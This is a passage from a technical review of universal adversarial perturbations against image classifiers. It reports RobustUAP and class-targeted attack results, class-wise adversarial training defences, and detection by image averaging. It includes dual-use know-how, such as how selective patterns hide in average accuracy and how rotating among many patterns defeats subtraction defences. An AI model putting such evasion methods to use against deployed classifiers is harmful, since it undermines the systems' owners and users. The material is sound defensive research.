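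In the hardest test, 86.4% of the distorted copies of a RobustUAP pattern passed the 60% mark. Undistorted, the pattern fooled the network on 91.3% of images; making it robust had lowered this rate by about four points. An attacker who does not know which distortions to expect can train on random mixtures of basic changes in colour, position and frequency. With this training, at least 58% of distorted copies passed the mark for every kind of distortion tested, including fog and JPEG compression. When a pattern was trained on fog alone, 95.2% of its copies passed the mark under fog, but only 0.1% did under the rotations and shifts.

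Xu and Singh also tried attacks from one class to another, using the same combination of distortions. The table shows the percentage of distorted copies that passed the 60% mark.

| Method | Toy poodle to Maltese dog | Perfume to padlock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal attack | 42.4 | 0.0 |
| Same attack, built from robust single-image steps | 85.6 | 5.1 |
| Gradient descent over random distortions | 99.1 | 63.8 |
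| RobustUAP | 99.8 | 76.4 |

The last row gives the share of distorted copies with a fooling ratio above 60%, not the fooling ratio itself. The 99.8% means that nearly every distorted copy made the classifier label more than 60% of the toy poodles as Maltese dogs, which could be true of a pattern with a fooling ratio of 65%. For perfume and padlocks, about a quarter of the distorted copies did not pass 60%. Xu and Singh note that it is easier to make a classifier mistake one dog for another than perfume for a padlock.

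They do not report leakage for these attacks. The loss, as they describe it, raises the target class's score and lowers the source class's, with no term for other classes. DTA leaked heavily without such a term, so a robust pattern for toy poodles may well cause many other images to be classified as Maltese dogs. Adding the term would be simple, but making it work could be difficult, because a correction that keeps jellyfish images from being misclassified when the pattern is straight may not do so when it is tilted by 8 degrees.

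This was also a simulation, because Xu and Singh had no equipment to print high-resolution transparent stickers. Their result is consistent with the LUTA prints that kept working when slightly rotated, because in the LUTA test the picture turned together with the pattern. The main text does not give the angle of rotation.

### Training against universal patterns

A defender can train the network to withstand patterns. Ordinary adversarial training searches for the worst perturbation for each training image separately, and adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the results:

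*min_θ (1/N) Σ_i max_(‖v_i‖ ≤ ε) L(θ, x_i + v_i, y_i)*

Here *x_i* is one of *N* training images, *y_i* its correct label, *v_i* its perturbation and ε the budget. The usual way to find *v_i* is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps for each image and so multiplies the computation needed for training.

Universal adversarial training, a method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses a single pattern *v* for all images, which moves the maximum outside the sum:

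*min_θ max_(‖v‖ ≤ ε) (1/N) Σ_i L(θ, x_i + v, y_i)*

For each batch, the method adds the current pattern to the images and computes the gradient of the loss once, with respect to both the weights and the pattern. It then updates both at the same time, changing the weights to lower the loss and the pattern to raise it. Since training needs the gradient for the weights anyway, updating the pattern adds almost no computation.

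The pattern has to keep changing during training. Earlier defenders computed universal patterns in advance and trained the network on images containing them. This helped only slightly, because the attacker can compute a new pattern for the retrained network. Another early method updated the pattern during training but took about 20 times as long as ordinary training.

### One pattern for each class

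A universal pattern harms some classes more than others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-wise Perturbations*, computed one for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell in every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, many classes kept high accuracy. Training against a single pattern therefore includes few effective attacks on the classes that the pattern barely affects.

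They replaced the single pattern with one pattern *v_c* for each class *c*:

*min_θ (1/N) Σ_c max_(‖v_c‖ ≤ ε) Σ_(i in c) L(θ, x_i + v_c, y_i)*

The algorithm starts with all patterns at zero and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch and add to each image the pattern for its correct class.
2. Compute the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights and the patterns.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
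4. Update the patterns to raise it.
5. Clip every entry of the patterns to the range from −ε to ε.

For any fixed weights, the worst loss with one perturbation per class is at least as high as with a single perturbation for all images, and no higher than with a separate perturbation for each image. A defender who prepares for a separate perturbation per class also prepares for the case where all classes share the same one, and preparing for a separate perturbation per image covers both.

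Benz and colleagues used a budget of 8 out of 255 and tested the hardened networks with an all-class universal pattern. WRN-28-10 is a wider variant of ResNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the pattern.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 / 20.9 | 96.2 / 20.2 | 76.5 / 6.6 | 81.9 / 5.4 |
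| PGD | 83.8 / 82.6 | 86.8 / 86.1 | 56.2 / 54.7 | 60.5 / 59.8 |
| Universal | 93.7 / 88.5 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 69.7 / 66.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 |
| Class-wise | 93.6 / 93.0 | 94.9 / 94.8 | 70.3 / 68.2 | 77.1 / 74.0 |

Class-wise training gives the highest accuracy under attack in all four columns. On CIFAR-10, the pattern then lowers the wide network's accuracy by only 0.1 points, but the training itself lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the loss on clean images is 4.8 points. In a further test with ten ImageNet classes, a wide network's accuracy under attack was 90.4% with class-wise training, compared with 81.3% with universal training.

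The advantage over universal training on CIFAR-10 is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code, so Benz and colleagues wrote their own version, which reached 89.8% accuracy under attack on the wide network. Shafahi and colleagues' best published figure is 91.8%, which would reduce the gain from 5 points to 3.

PGD training looks worst of the three hardened versions when judged by accuracy under attack, mainly because it lowers accuracy on clean images so much. When judged by the drop in accuracy, the measure used for CD-UAP, it does better than universal training in all four columns and better than class-wise training in both CIFAR-100 columns. A defender worried about one class being singled out may care more about this drop than about accuracy under attack.

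### Why the class-wise patterns are not selective

The patterns in this defence resemble class-wide attacks because each is computed for one class. However, the search does not try to leave other classes unaffected, so the pattern for "ship" is not penalised if it also makes the network mislabel trucks. Benz and colleagues report that their patterns do harm other classes very effectively.

During training, the correct label of every image is known, so the "ship" pattern can be added only to ships. An attacker adding patterns to a stream of unknown images doesn't have these labels. Benz and colleagues say their class-wise patterns therefore could not be used as an attack in practice. An attacker could add the "ship" pattern to every image, but it would then behave like an ordinary universal pattern.

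### Selective attacks and average accuracy

The published scores are averages over all classes, so they can almost completely hide a selective attack. If a pattern made a network mislabel every image of one CIFAR-100 class and no others, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. That is less than the 3.1 points the wide class-wise network lost to a universal pattern.

Universal training has the same weakness because its objective averages the loss over all images. Suppose that, with ten equally common classes, one pattern raises the loss by 0.5 on every image and another raises it by 4 on ships but leaves it unchanged on other classes. The average increases are 0.5 and 0.4, so training concentrates on the first pattern, although the second would defeat the network on ships.

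Class-wise training would find the second pattern when it searches for the worst pattern for ships. More generally, a class-wide attack is one pattern within the budget, so it can't raise the loss on its source class more than the worst pattern for that class does. If a network still labels nearly all ships correctly under that worst pattern, neither a targeted nor an untargeted attack on ships can succeed. In principle, class-wise training therefore defends against selective attacks, even though its own patterns are not selective.

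This argument has two limits. Training takes only one step per batch for all the patterns, so it may miss the worst pattern for some class. The protection also applies only within the training budget of 8, while the CD-UAP attacks on CIFAR used 10 and DTA used 15.

Benz and colleagues tested their networks against all-class patterns but not against CD-UAP or DTA, which members of the same group had developed. The networks' accuracies on individual classes give some indirect evidence of how they would withstand those attacks. After universal training, accuracy under a universal pattern was still relatively low for "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog". Class-wise training raised it considerably for all four. An attacker who can choose the source class would start with the weakest one, so improving the weakest classes is more useful here than raising the average. A direct test would run CD-UAP and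 DTA against the hardened networks, once for each source class, and report the worst result.

Xu and Singh tried a related defence, training a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 against their distortion-proof patterns. Only 0.4% of distorted copies then fooled the network on more than 60% of images, and its accuracy on clean images was still 90.1%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered the share to 0.2%, but accuracy was only 83.5% and training took 48 minutes instead of 12. Counting the copies that pass the 60% mark is even less suited to selective attacks than average accuracy, because a pattern that fooled the network on every image of one CIFAR-10 class and no others would fool it on only 10% of all images and count as a complete failure.

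### Detecting a fixed pattern

Other defences do not change how the network is trained. Akhtar and colleagues describe two approaches. One detects the perturbation in an image, and the other weakens its effect by changing the network or the image. They warn that later attacks have often overcome such defences. In 2021, Benz and colleagues considered adversarial training the only defence that strong white-box attacks had not broken.

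A defence designed for universal patterns, such as the one in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), may not work well against selective ones. A detector that looks for one label dominating the network's output would catch the leakiest LUTA patterns on ImageNet, but it would have a weaker signal with faces, where leakage is only about 2%.

Selectivity hides the errors, but the pattern is still in every image, so a defender could look for it by averaging images. Across ordinary photographs, the value at one pixel position has a standard deviation of roughly 60 out of 255. For the average of 1,000 unrelated photographs, this falls to about 60/√1,000, or 1.9. A pattern that adds 10 at that position would stand out against an average from before the attack. This assumes that the scenes and lighting stay much the same overall, which may not hold for a real camera.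 Averaging works equally well for selective and indiscriminate patterns.

A defender who has estimated the pattern should be able to undo most of the attack by subtracting the estimate from each image. According to Xu and Singh, Bahramali and colleagues found that subtraction and adversarial training were both highly effective against a single universal pattern in wireless communication. The attacker countered by generating a set of patterns and varying them. LUTA could supply such a set, since different runs on the same pair of classes produce different patterns. If an attacker switched among 20 of them at random, each would contribute only a twentieth of its strength to the average, and subtracting that average would leave most of the pattern in any one image.
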